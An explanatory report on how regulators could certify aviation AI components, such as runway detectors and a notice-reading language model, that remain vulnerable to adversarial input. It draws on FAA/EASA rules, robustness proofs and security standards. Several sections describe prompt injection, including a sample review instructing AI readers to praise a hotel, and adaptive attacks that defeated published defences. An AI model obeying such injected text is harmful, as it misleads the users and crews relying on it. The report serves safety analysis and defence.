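# Certifying AI components that cannot be made robust to adversarial input

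## What certification demands and why adversarial input is a problem for it

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets its safety requirements. Airliners need it before they carry passengers, and so does the equipment installed in them. Engineers would now like to install some components that use artificial intelligence, such as programs that find a runway in a camera image or read text and suggest what to do about it. A person who controls part of such a component's input can craft it to make the component produce a wrong or harmful output. Input crafted this way is called adversarial input. No known method makes these components fully resistant to it, so a regulator who receives an application for one has to ask whether any conditions would make the component acceptable anyway.

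Civil aviation is a useful case because its regulators have set unusually precise limits on how bad an outcome may be and how often it may happen.

### Who certifies, and what they certify

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Their rules for large aeroplanes are similar, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) brought the American text closer to the European one. According to that rule, where the two texts differ, a manufacturer that wants both approvals must satisfy both, or obtain an exemption or a finding that its design is equally safe.

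Neither agency dictates engineering practice in detail. Industry bodies such as SAE International and RTCA write the technical standards, the agencies recognise some of these as acceptable ways to show compliance, and each applicant then agrees with its regulator on which to use (Durand, Dubois and Moss, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, 2023). An applicant may also propose its own method, which matters for AI because the existing standards fit it badly.

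Approval covers a system in a stated use. The central rule (section 25.1309 in the American code, CS 25.1309 in the European one) applies to equipment as installed in the aeroplane. Under the FAA's guidance on that rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), how much the applicant must show depends on how the equipment could affect the flight. Playing films is not a safety function, so the applicant for a passenger entertainment system mostly has to show that it will not start a fire, give anyone a shock or disturb other equipment.

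Whether an AI component is safe also depends on what its output is used for. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) describe a small AI system they built to identify the type of light at the end of an aircraft's wiring from electrical measurements. The system needs little rigour for cabin lighting, but the highest level the standards require for emergency lighting. Its errors also vary widely in severity. Mistaking one colour of LED for another has no safety effect, but mistaking some other device for an LED, and powering it accordingly, could start a fire, which the researchers class as catastrophic.

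### How bad, and how often

The unit of this analysis is the failure condition, an effect of failures on the aircraft and its occupants. The table lists the FAA's four grades of failure condition with their usual limits for large aeroplanes. The right-hand columns give the matching software assurance level and the number of objectives developers must meet at that level, as listed in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

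| Grade | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
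| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |

The class below these, for conditions with no safety effect, has no probability limit and corresponds to level E, which has no objectives. The figure for minor conditions is only a reference value, and applicants do not have to calculate anything to show that they meet it. For the other three grades, the ranges in EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2023) are the same as the American ones.

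These figures are averages over the life of an aircraft type. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur by the total hours that all aircraft of that type will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates three million hours annually. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a given catastrophic condition would occur in that fleet about once in 330 years, so nobody should expect to see it.

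A low probability of failure is not enough by itself. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that it not result from a single failure. The FAA has the same requirement, and it tells engineers to assume that any single element will fail during any flight, however reliable it is. It also treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so the failures of two computers running the same faulty program count as one.

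### Assurance levels

Service records show roughly how often a hydraulic valve wears out, but software does not wear out. A program gives a wrong answer because someone made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and it will give that answer again whenever the same circumstances recur. The FAA calls such mistakes errors and distinguishes them from failures, though errors can cause failures.

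Engineers can find errors in a simple device by testing everything it can do, but a complex device has too many possible states for that. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance in place of exhaustive testing. Development assurance is planned, systematic work that gives enough confidence that errors "have been identified and corrected". How much of this work the applicant must do depends on how severe the worst effect of an error could be.

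For software, the usual standard is DO-178C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces its present scale of levels to the 1992 edition, which tied each level to the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on an aircraft. Moving from level C to level A adds relatively few objectives but requires much more independent checking. At level A, 33 objectives must be checked by someone other than the author, compared with 8 at level C. Under the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), the applicant proposes the levels and justifies them in its certification plan.

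A team that completes all the work for level A has shown that it looked for errors as hard as the standard demands. The level is easy to misread as a failure rate of once in a billion hours, but the team has not measured how often its program fails.

### Software that learns its behaviour

DO-178C assumes that engineers write down what the program must do, programmers write code that does it, and testers check the result. Each requirement is linked to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines, and the test results. An inspector can follow these links in either direction, which also exposes any code that serves no requirement.

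A trained model is made differently. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, define it as a mathematical formula that results from applying a learning algorithm to data. In a neural network, the formula consists of layers of simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on often millions of numbers called weights and biases. Engineers choose the general shape of the formula, and the learning algorithm adjusts the numbers until the outputs match a large collection of examples for which people have supplied the right answers. Engineers then test the model on examples the algorithm has not used. In the designs that aviation researchers mostly study, the numbers stay fixed after training, so the model does not keep learning in service. The AI component consists of this model and ordinary code that prepares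 its inputs and processes its outputs.

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses runway detection to explain why anyone would build aircraft equipment with machine learning. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look through every sensor, in all weather and light. But engineers can collect millions of pictures and hope that these supply what the written requirements leave out.

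The weights in a neural network break the chain from requirement to code. An engineer can usually derive the numbers in a conventional program from physics or from a requirement, but cannot do this for an individual weight. Durand and colleagues point out that one cannot trace a weight's effect on the output either, since different groups of weights come into play for different inputs. The code that performs the arithmetic may be short and fully traceable, but an inspector who reads all of it will still not know what the component does when it sees a wet runway at dusk. Developers also cannot guarantee, by the usual methods, that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. Vidot and colleagues expected that the regulations themselves could stay as they were, at least for models that do not learn in service, but they found no standard that would let an applicant demonstrate compliance.

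### Two forms of adversarial input

An adversarial example is an adversarial input that an attacker makes by slightly changing an image or signal, often in a way a person would not notice. In a well-known laboratory demonstration, researchers added faint, calculated noise to a photograph of a panda. People still saw a panda, but the network, which had classified the original correctly, now classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Durand and colleagues call the underlying defect local instability, meaning that a small difference in the input can produce a large difference in the output.

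In prompt injection, someone places text in material that a language model will read, so that the model follows it as an instruction. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise reviews of a hotel, and one review contains an instruction for any AI reading it to call the hotel the best in town. If the summary does so, the injection has worked, and the person who asked for the summary may never see the instruction.

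Neither attack requires access to the component, which runs exactly as its developers built it.

### Why ordinary assurance does not settle the matter

Development assurance involves finding and correcting errors, and the applicant shows the regulator evidence of both. A weakness to adversarial input can remain in the delivered component even when the developers know about it and complete every task for level A, because the weakness lies in how the model generalises from its data and there is no faulty line of code to rewrite.

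The probability limits do not help much either, because they describe chance events. The FAA asks applicants to consider external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. A separate assessment process covers deliberate attacks on electronic systems. Luettig and colleagues remark in passing that the certification process assumes "human-designed systems with good intentions".

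A pattern on the ground might make a runway detector misplace the runway. If that pattern would arise by accident once in 10¹² flight hours, then as a natural hazard it is a thousand times rarer than the strictest limit requires. But if somebody works out the pattern and lays it beside a runway, that figure no longer applies, because the pattern will be there for every approach until somebody removes it.

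Durand and colleagues think adversarial attacks are unlikely to affect images at the scale of an airport, and they want robustness to small variations mainly because these also occur in normal operation. They may well be right about runways. But their judgement depends on attackers' means and motives, which can change after the aircraft enters service. It also carries over poorly to a component that reads text from outside, because an attacker can shape that input by doing little more than typing.

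A regulator that insists developers remove the weakness first will approve no component of this kind, including those whose worst output could do little harm. But if it accepts the weakness as a known limitation and requires nothing more, it approves equipment that a stranger can cause to fail on purpose. Fail-safe design suggests an alternative, because engineers already assume that any single element will fail and design the rest of the aircraft to cope. Assuming that an AI component will fail at the moment an attacker chooses is the same kind of assumption, though a more severe one than assuming that a pipe will burst.

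### Two invented examples

Neither of the following systems exists. Both are inventions, simple enough to follow through the whole argument.

**Example A** is a runway detector on a large aeroplane. A forward-facing camera feeds a neural network, which marks the edges and the near end of the runway in each image. Conventional software uses the marks to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the correct approach path, and the autopilot steers by that position during the last part of the approach. The attacker cannot touch the aircraft but can change the camera's view by placing something on the ground near the runway. If the detector then marks the runway in the wrong place and nothing else on board catches the mistake, the aircraft may come down beside the runway or short of it. This is a catastrophic failure condition, which puts the detector at level A.

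**Example B** is a language model on a flight-deck computer. It reads notices to pilots, the short official messages that announce closed runways, radio beacons out of service and restricted airspace. It compares them with the flight plan and proposes route changes, which the pilots accept or reject. The attacker is anyone who can get wording into a notice, or into other text that the model reads with the notices. A harmful output might be a diversion to an airport with a closed runway, or a proposal that omits a restriction the pilots needed to know about. Research on certifying learned software has mostly addressed systems like Example A. Agogino and colleagues, for instance, cover only fixed networks trained on labelled examples and exclude reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train language models.

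The grade for B is harder to settle than the grade for A. The FAA gives routine flight plan changes as an example of the slight extra workload associated with a minor condition, and if the pilots check every proposal against the original notices, a bad one may add no more work than that. If they have stopped checking, the same proposal could take the aircraft somewhere dangerous. An applicant that wants credit for the pilots' checking must verify that they will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time. It cannot instead assign a small probability to their missing the problem, because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew error.

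## What it means to say a component cannot be made robust

An engineer who says that a component cannot be made robust may mean that robustness has been proved impossible, that nobody has found a method that achieves it, that known methods protect only against small, measured changes to the input, or that protection reduces accuracy too much. These claims rest on different evidence, and a regulator would act on them differently. Only a proof would settle the matter permanently, because researchers may yet find a method that nobody has today.

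Any test of whether a component can be made robust needs a definition of robustness. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard one for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. It treats an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour in each pixel. An image of class c has an adversarial example within distance ε if the classifier gives a label other than c to some input at most ε away. The distance is usually Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the numbers. Whether a person would notice the change matters more on a flight deck, but nobody can calculate with that, so proofs and guarantees use distance.

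### What the geometric proofs assume

The best-known impossibility arguments rely on the fact that in a space with many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any region that covers half of it. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a hemisphere and everything within 0.1 of it make up about 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, they make up about 99%. Theorems called isoperimetric inequalities show that any other region covering half the sphere has at least as much of the surface within the same distance.

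Shafahi and colleagues apply this to classifiers. Suppose a classifier labels no more than half of all possible images "runway". The other labels then cover at least half, so nearly every possible image is within a small change of one that is not labeled "runway". If real runway images are spread widely enough among the possible ones, nearly all of them are either already misclassified or a small change away from being misclassified, however well the classifier is designed.

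For images with values between 0 and 1, they prove that this holds for at least the following fraction of a class:

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, compared with an even spread over all possible images. It is at least 1, and when U and ε are both 1, the formula gives 99.97%. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and two such images can be up to 388 apart, so a step of 1 is tiny.

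An engineer can dispute several of the theorem's premises. It covers only classifiers that label every input, including images of pure static. It counts a different label within distance ε as a failure even if the nearby image actually belongs to the other class. Most importantly, it is informative only if U is small, and for real photographs U is probably enormous because neighbouring pixels tend to match, which confines the images of one class to a tiny part of the space.

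The theorem becomes uninformative if a class's images are even slightly crowded together. Suppose the images filled the space evenly, except that the same twelve of each image's 150,528 numbers never rose above one half. U would be 2¹², or 4,096, and at ε = 1 the formula would give a negative fraction. At ε = 10, which Shafahi and colleagues use in an illustration, a little over 900 such numbers would make the fraction negative.

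In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, a classifier of small colour photographs was far easier to fool than a classifier of handwritten digits, though the images had about as many dimensions. That fits their theory, because images of digits are more tightly clustered. They also point out that a classifier can escape the theorem if it may answer "don't know", although an attacker can then push it into giving no answer. Since nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, they call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed".

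*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem in which the distribution is known exactly. The classifier had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, a neural network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found errors, on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

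They also proved that if any classifier of these spheres gets a fraction μ of the points on the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.27 for an error rate of one in a billion. Making errors ten million times rarer therefore less than triples the limit on how far an attacker must move a point on average.

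The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained one, using a simpler network whose form happened to suit the problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another method that is nearly perfect on the spheres even under attack. With real images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues found that geometry left a lot of room for improvement. For an ordinary network with 0.7% errors, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3, but they constructed a set of errors covering 1% of the images for which it was 6.59. They conclude that even if similar limits held for real data, better generalisation would bring more robustness.

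Later proofs cover more cases. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the two-sphere limit to other distributions with a known formula. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that adversarial examples exist for a common type of image network when its weights are random, but a trained network's weights are not random. None of these results covers the runway detector of Example A, which marks positions in real camera images. Mathematicians have proved that robustness is impossible for some idealised problems, but nobody has shown this for aircraft equipment.

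### A guarantee for small changes

For image classifiers there is even a proof in the other direction. Randomized smoothing is a way of running a classifier so that small changes to the image provably cannot alter its answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the modern form of the guarantee in 2019. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Make many copies of the image, and add to every number in every copy a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
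3. Run the network on all the copies and count the labels. The most common label is the answer.
4. From the counts, calculate a cautious low estimate, pA, of how often the winning label comes up, and a cautious high estimate, pB, for the runner-up.
5. Calculate the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Changing the image by a Euclidean distance of less than R cannot alter the answer. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the winner's share falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises from pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two shares become equal when r = R.

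Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The same arithmetic limits the network without smoothing. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses an isoperimetric inequality to relate the error rate in random noise to the distance to the nearest error. If a network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.5, then at least half of the copies lie within 1.16 of an error.

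A radius of 1.16 covers very little. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 colour image, it allows each to change by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps on an ordinary screen. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels, under 1% of the picture, and changes each number there by 0.5 moves the image a distance of 17.3, about fifteen times the radius. With pA and pB unchanged, an engineer would need σ of about 7.4 to cover the sticker. The noise would then have a standard deviation more than seven times the whole range from black to white, and no network could find a runway in the image.

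The guarantee therefore suits an attacker who can add only faint noise to the signal. The attacker in Example A puts an object on the ground, and the resulting change in the image can exceed 1.16. The text in Example B has no comparable radius. Adding the word "not" to a notice is a small edit that reverses its meaning, and an injected instruction can be just as effective when it is several sentences long.

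### The price in accuracy

Noise also hides details that the network uses to classify images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter tested smoothing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. As they raised the noise level σ from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67% to 57% to 44%. At σ = 0.25, the network was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of the photographs. For each photograph they used 100,000 noisy copies and accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the certificate was wrong. A runway detector that certified ten images a second this way would have to run its network a million times a second.

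The loss of accuracy is not fixed, however. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised the 49% to 71%, largely by using a second model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Gilmer and colleagues also mention work on handwritten digits in which training on attacked images increased robustness without adding ordinary errors. A claim that robustness reduces accuracy too much therefore applies to a particular method, task and year. An applicant can measure the loss and weigh it against the benefit, which makes this the easiest of the four claims to settle.

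Bounds on average risk are easier to obtain than bounds on the worst case. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a doctoral thesis written jointly with Airbus, derives bounds on the average risk over possible perturbations. The average is a sensible target for rain on a lens or sensor noise, but not for adversarial input, because an attacker will look for the worst case.

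### Defences that stopped working

The claim that no known method achieves robustness rests on a long record of failed defences. Shafahi and colleagues describe a field in which researchers publish a defence and others soon break it. In 2018, for example, one team broke a group of defences from a single conference. Training a model against new attacks generated throughout the process has held up better, but Gilmer and colleagues note that researchers still found errors just beyond the distance used in training.

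The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to get past the developer's limits. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Many evaluations of this kind use a fixed list of known attacks, or a general attack program that nobody has adapted to the defence.

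Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed an input, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Some used the model's gradients, some used reinforcement learning to train another language model as the attacker, and some built new attacks from the best earlier ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

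| Kind of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden test of whether the input has diverted the model | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

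Nasr and colleagues tested whether each of twelve defences could withstand a determined attacker, and none could. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks. On a selected subset of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The defences faced different tests, so their percentages cannot be used to rank them, and an attacker with less time or computing power would do worse. The twelve failures do not prove that another defence would fail, but they are a good reason not to accept one based only on its results against a fixed set of attacks.

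### The argument that language models are inherently confusable

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives a reason to expect more failures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), where David C is a technical director, published the article in December 2025. David C notes that developers using a language model join their own instructions and outside material into a single text, the prompt. The model processes all of it in the same way, by predicting which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Current defences try to detect attacks, mark the data or train the model to favour the real instructions, but each tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

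The comparison is with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. A website asks for a surname and pastes the reply into a command written in SQL, a language many databases use. An attacker types part of a command instead of a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can now prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it. The database treats whatever later fills the blank as data. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

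David C instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because its developers can lower the risk without being able to remove it. The article recommends conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

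The weakest step in the argument is from "the model predicts the next token" to "the risk will always remain". A model that predicts tokens can still learn to treat quoted material differently from its developer's instructions, and current models do so most of the time. Someone might also invent a model with a real internal boundary, and David C's wording ("may never", "a good chance") allows for that. The argument does establish that present models offer no guarantee comparable to the database's.

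StruQ, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, is close to a direct trial of the SQL remedy. It puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input. A database enforces this separation, but StruQ relies on training the model with examples to obey only the instructions. Attackers who could write only in the data part still succeeded in every case tested.

Another difference from SQL would remain even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly. A surname should not change what a database command does, but a notice to pilots is supposed to change the route that the model in Example B proposes. If an attacker gets a false closure into a properly worded notice, the model can treat the notice purely as data and still propose a harmful diversion.

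### Attack rates in 2026

Measured attack rates have nevertheless fallen substantially. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a benchmark that uses prompt injections collected in public competitions to estimate how often an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives 1.0% for 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the company's previous model. Anthropic also lists Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2% and most other developers' models between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests used somewhat different attacks and safeguards. Anthropic has since announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

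Models that operate a computer through its screen have quickly become more resistant to attack. In February 2026, the news site VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In Anthropic's September test of Fable 5.1, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, though the two tests may not have used the same scenarios. Anthropic also tested browser use with its strongest safeguards on, using attacks its testers had developed against an older model, and none succeeded in any of 110 scenarios. Results like these led The Decoder, another news site, to suggest that the earlier Claude Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, though the same article cited OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

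Anthropic's tests with a stronger attacker make the low figures look less reliable. Gray Swan built an attack program called Shade that learns from its results, and later trained a stronger version. Each version had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of tasks with at least one success. All three models used extended reasoning. Probes, an extra safeguard, check outside material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

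| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

A better attacker raised the success rate against Sonnet 5 from 0.3% to 19.47% on the same tasks. Anthropic considers the stronger test far more favourable to attackers than real life, because Gray Swan trained the attacking program on the tasks used in the test. Real attackers usually do not know their target so well, and repeated attempts may expose them. But anyone who can buy the equipment in Example B can practise on it in private.

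The Fable 5.1 figure has another explanation. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is impressive, but the test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests passed to the older model. A certifier would have to assess the product as installed, including the older model.

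Falling attack success rates refute one meaning of "irreducible", because they show that developers can make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't show that any known method rules such attacks out. A success rate depends on both the model and the particular attacker, and the attacker can improve after the regulator certifies the model.

### A working definition

For certification, a component has an irreducible weakness if an attacker can give it inputs that could make it produce a harmful output, and no available method guarantees that it will handle all such inputs safely. The certifier must then assume that the weakness is present and an attacker can trigger it.

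Whether a component meets this definition depends on its use, because the use determines which inputs an attacker can reach. The definition does not require a proof that robustness is impossible. If the only possible attack on a camera were faint electrical noise, and the certified radius covered that noise, the camera's classifier would have no irreducible weakness in that use. The wiring identifier of Luettig, Akhiat and Daw might also have none, if it reads so few measurements that engineers can check its answer across their whole range.

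Whether a component meets the definition can also change over time. Someone may find a method whose guarantee covers stickers or sentences, and a certifier could then drop the assumption for components that use it. A lower score on a benchmark would not justify dropping it. Both invented examples currently meet the definition. The runway detector meets it because objects on the ground can change the image by far more than any practical radius, and the notice reader meets it because no guarantee covers the text it reads.

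## How avionics standards assess deliberate attack

A failure rate works for a valve because valves wear out regardless of where the aircraft is or what else has gone wrong. Attackers choose whether to attack, and they take the aircraft's location and any other failures into account, so a failure rate does not suit a deliberate attack.

The fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes in the earlier example flies three million hours a year, or 90 million hours in 30 years. If nobody attacks it, the rate of catastrophic attacks is zero. If one attack destroys one aeroplane, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, eleven times the limit for a catastrophic condition. An engineer has no way to choose between these figures beforehand. According to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for the US Congress, nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on avionics.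 That record is little help because next year's attackers may have better tools or a stronger motive, whereas valves wear out in much the same way from year to year.

Attackers also repeat what works. If a pattern on the ground misleads a runway detector on only one approach in a hundred, and 200 aircraft with that detector land there every day, it will mislead a detector about twice a day until somebody removes it.

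Another common calculation does not hold when an attacker chooses the moment to act. If two devices each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion. An attacker who can disable one device and deceive the other will do both at once, so the failures are no longer independent.

RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018) says that the aviation industry's safety methods had never had to deal with intentional disruption. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, therefore wrote a separate set of standards for it.

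### Severity and difficulty

The security standards keep the severity grades used for accidental faults. In EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a study outside consultants wrote for the agency, an attack and an accidental fault lead to the same kind of failure condition and differ only in intent. A failure condition caused by an attacker is called a threat condition. An aircraft that lands short of the runway is in equal danger whether an attacker's paint or a programming mistake caused the short landing, so both cases are graded "catastrophic".

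Security assessments consider how difficult an attack would be instead of how often it would occur. The main European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), defines risk as severity combined with "the potentiality to attack (or, inversely, the difficulty of attacking)". AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance". In its proposed rule *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the FAA similarly expects applicants to assess how severe each threat condition would be and how likely somebody is to exploit the vulnerability behind it. Neither agency gives a limit per flight hour for attacks.

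An assessor can judge how difficult an attack would be by asking what access, knowledge, equipment and time it would take. The assessor can answer these questions without knowing whether anyone wants to attack. The answers are judgements, though, and they can go out of date when someone publishes a better tool.

How difficult an attack must be depends on the aircraft. In EASA's example, a threat condition with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat and the scenario, while the same risk may be acceptable on a large helicopter.

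### The assessment, step by step

Each standard has an American and a European number, and EASA treats the two versions as equivalent. DO-326A/ED-202A defines the process, DO-356A/ED-203A describes the methods, and DO-355/ED-204 covers security after the aircraft enters service.

EASA's summary of the process comes down to seven steps. A stolen maintenance laptop serves as the example here.

1. **Describe the security environment.** This means the outside people, organisations and procedures that the assessment relies on. The applicant might assume that airlines lock their maintenance laptops away.
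2. **Identify the assets.** These are the things an attacker could harm or misuse, such as the software in a flight-control computer.
3. **Trace the attack paths.** One path runs from a stolen laptop through the data-loading port to that software.
4. **Assess the safety consequences.** Altered flight-control software could cause a crash, so the threat condition is catastrophic.
5. **Judge the level of threat, given the protection already present.** If the computer accepts only digitally signed software, the thief also needs the manufacturer's secret signing key.
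6. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** If it is, the applicant writes the justification for certification and explains how to keep the risk acceptable in service.
7. **If it is not, mitigate and reassess.** The applicant chooses a protective measure, builds it, evaluates how well it works and returns to step 6. This continues until every residual risk is acceptable.

The assessment runs alongside the ordinary safety and design work, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. The FAA's proposed rule would also require applicants to consider systems in relation to one another, because an attack can spread between them.

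The assumptions in the first step sometimes get too little scrutiny. At a June 2025 meeting of the joint committee that maintains these standards, Boeing reported that many assumptions made about airlines during product development had not been validated, and that it was taking steps to correct this, according to the minutes (RTCA, 2025). A design that is safe only if airport staff inspect the ground beside the runway every morning depends on the same kind of unvalidated assumption.

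When a risk needs mitigation, EASA wants applicants to verify the protective measure by analysis, robustness testing, inspection and review, and where necessary by testing from an attacker's point of view. If the measure is a separate device that limits the damage a neural network can cause, the applicant can present evidence about the device even though nobody can produce equivalent evidence about the network.

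After approval, manufacturers must also assess threats that nobody foresaw during certification, and must tell operators and the authority if one of them creates an unacceptable threat condition.

### Security assurance levels

A protective measure can contain mistakes. Security assurance is the work that provides confidence and evidence that a system meets its security requirements. *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (Blecken, Hintze and God) compares it to the development assurance that engineers already do for safety. The risk assessment determines the security assurance level (SAL), which determines how many security objectives the developers must meet. Some of these objectives are specific to security, and others concern how the developers build the product.

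The two kinds of level are separate because the software standard DO-178C, as Blecken and colleagues point out, does not address security. A team could complete every objective for software level A without considering what an attacker might do to the program.

SALs also help when one company makes the equipment and another installs it. A supplier can get equipment approved separately from the aircraft, with a SAL for each security measure in it. The aircraft manufacturer can then take credit for those measures, depending on its own assessment of the whole aircraft.

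A security assurance level (SAL) describes how carefully people developed and checked a security measure. A high SAL for a filter that checks digital signatures is good evidence that the filter works. But a high SAL would not remove a neural network's weakness to adversarial input, and neither would a high software level.

### The texts in force in 2026

In October 2024, EUROCAE replaced ED-202A with ED-202B, *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (EUROCAE, 2024). The new edition explains the security process better, gives more guidance on assessing changes to an existing product and adds a questionnaire for that purpose. In its consultation on the draft, EUROCAE (2024) explained that applicants needed to know the minimum work required when a change brings security threats to a product certified without security requirements. An airline that adds an AI component to an older aircraft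 would be in this position. None of the listed changes replaces the combination of severity and difficulty.

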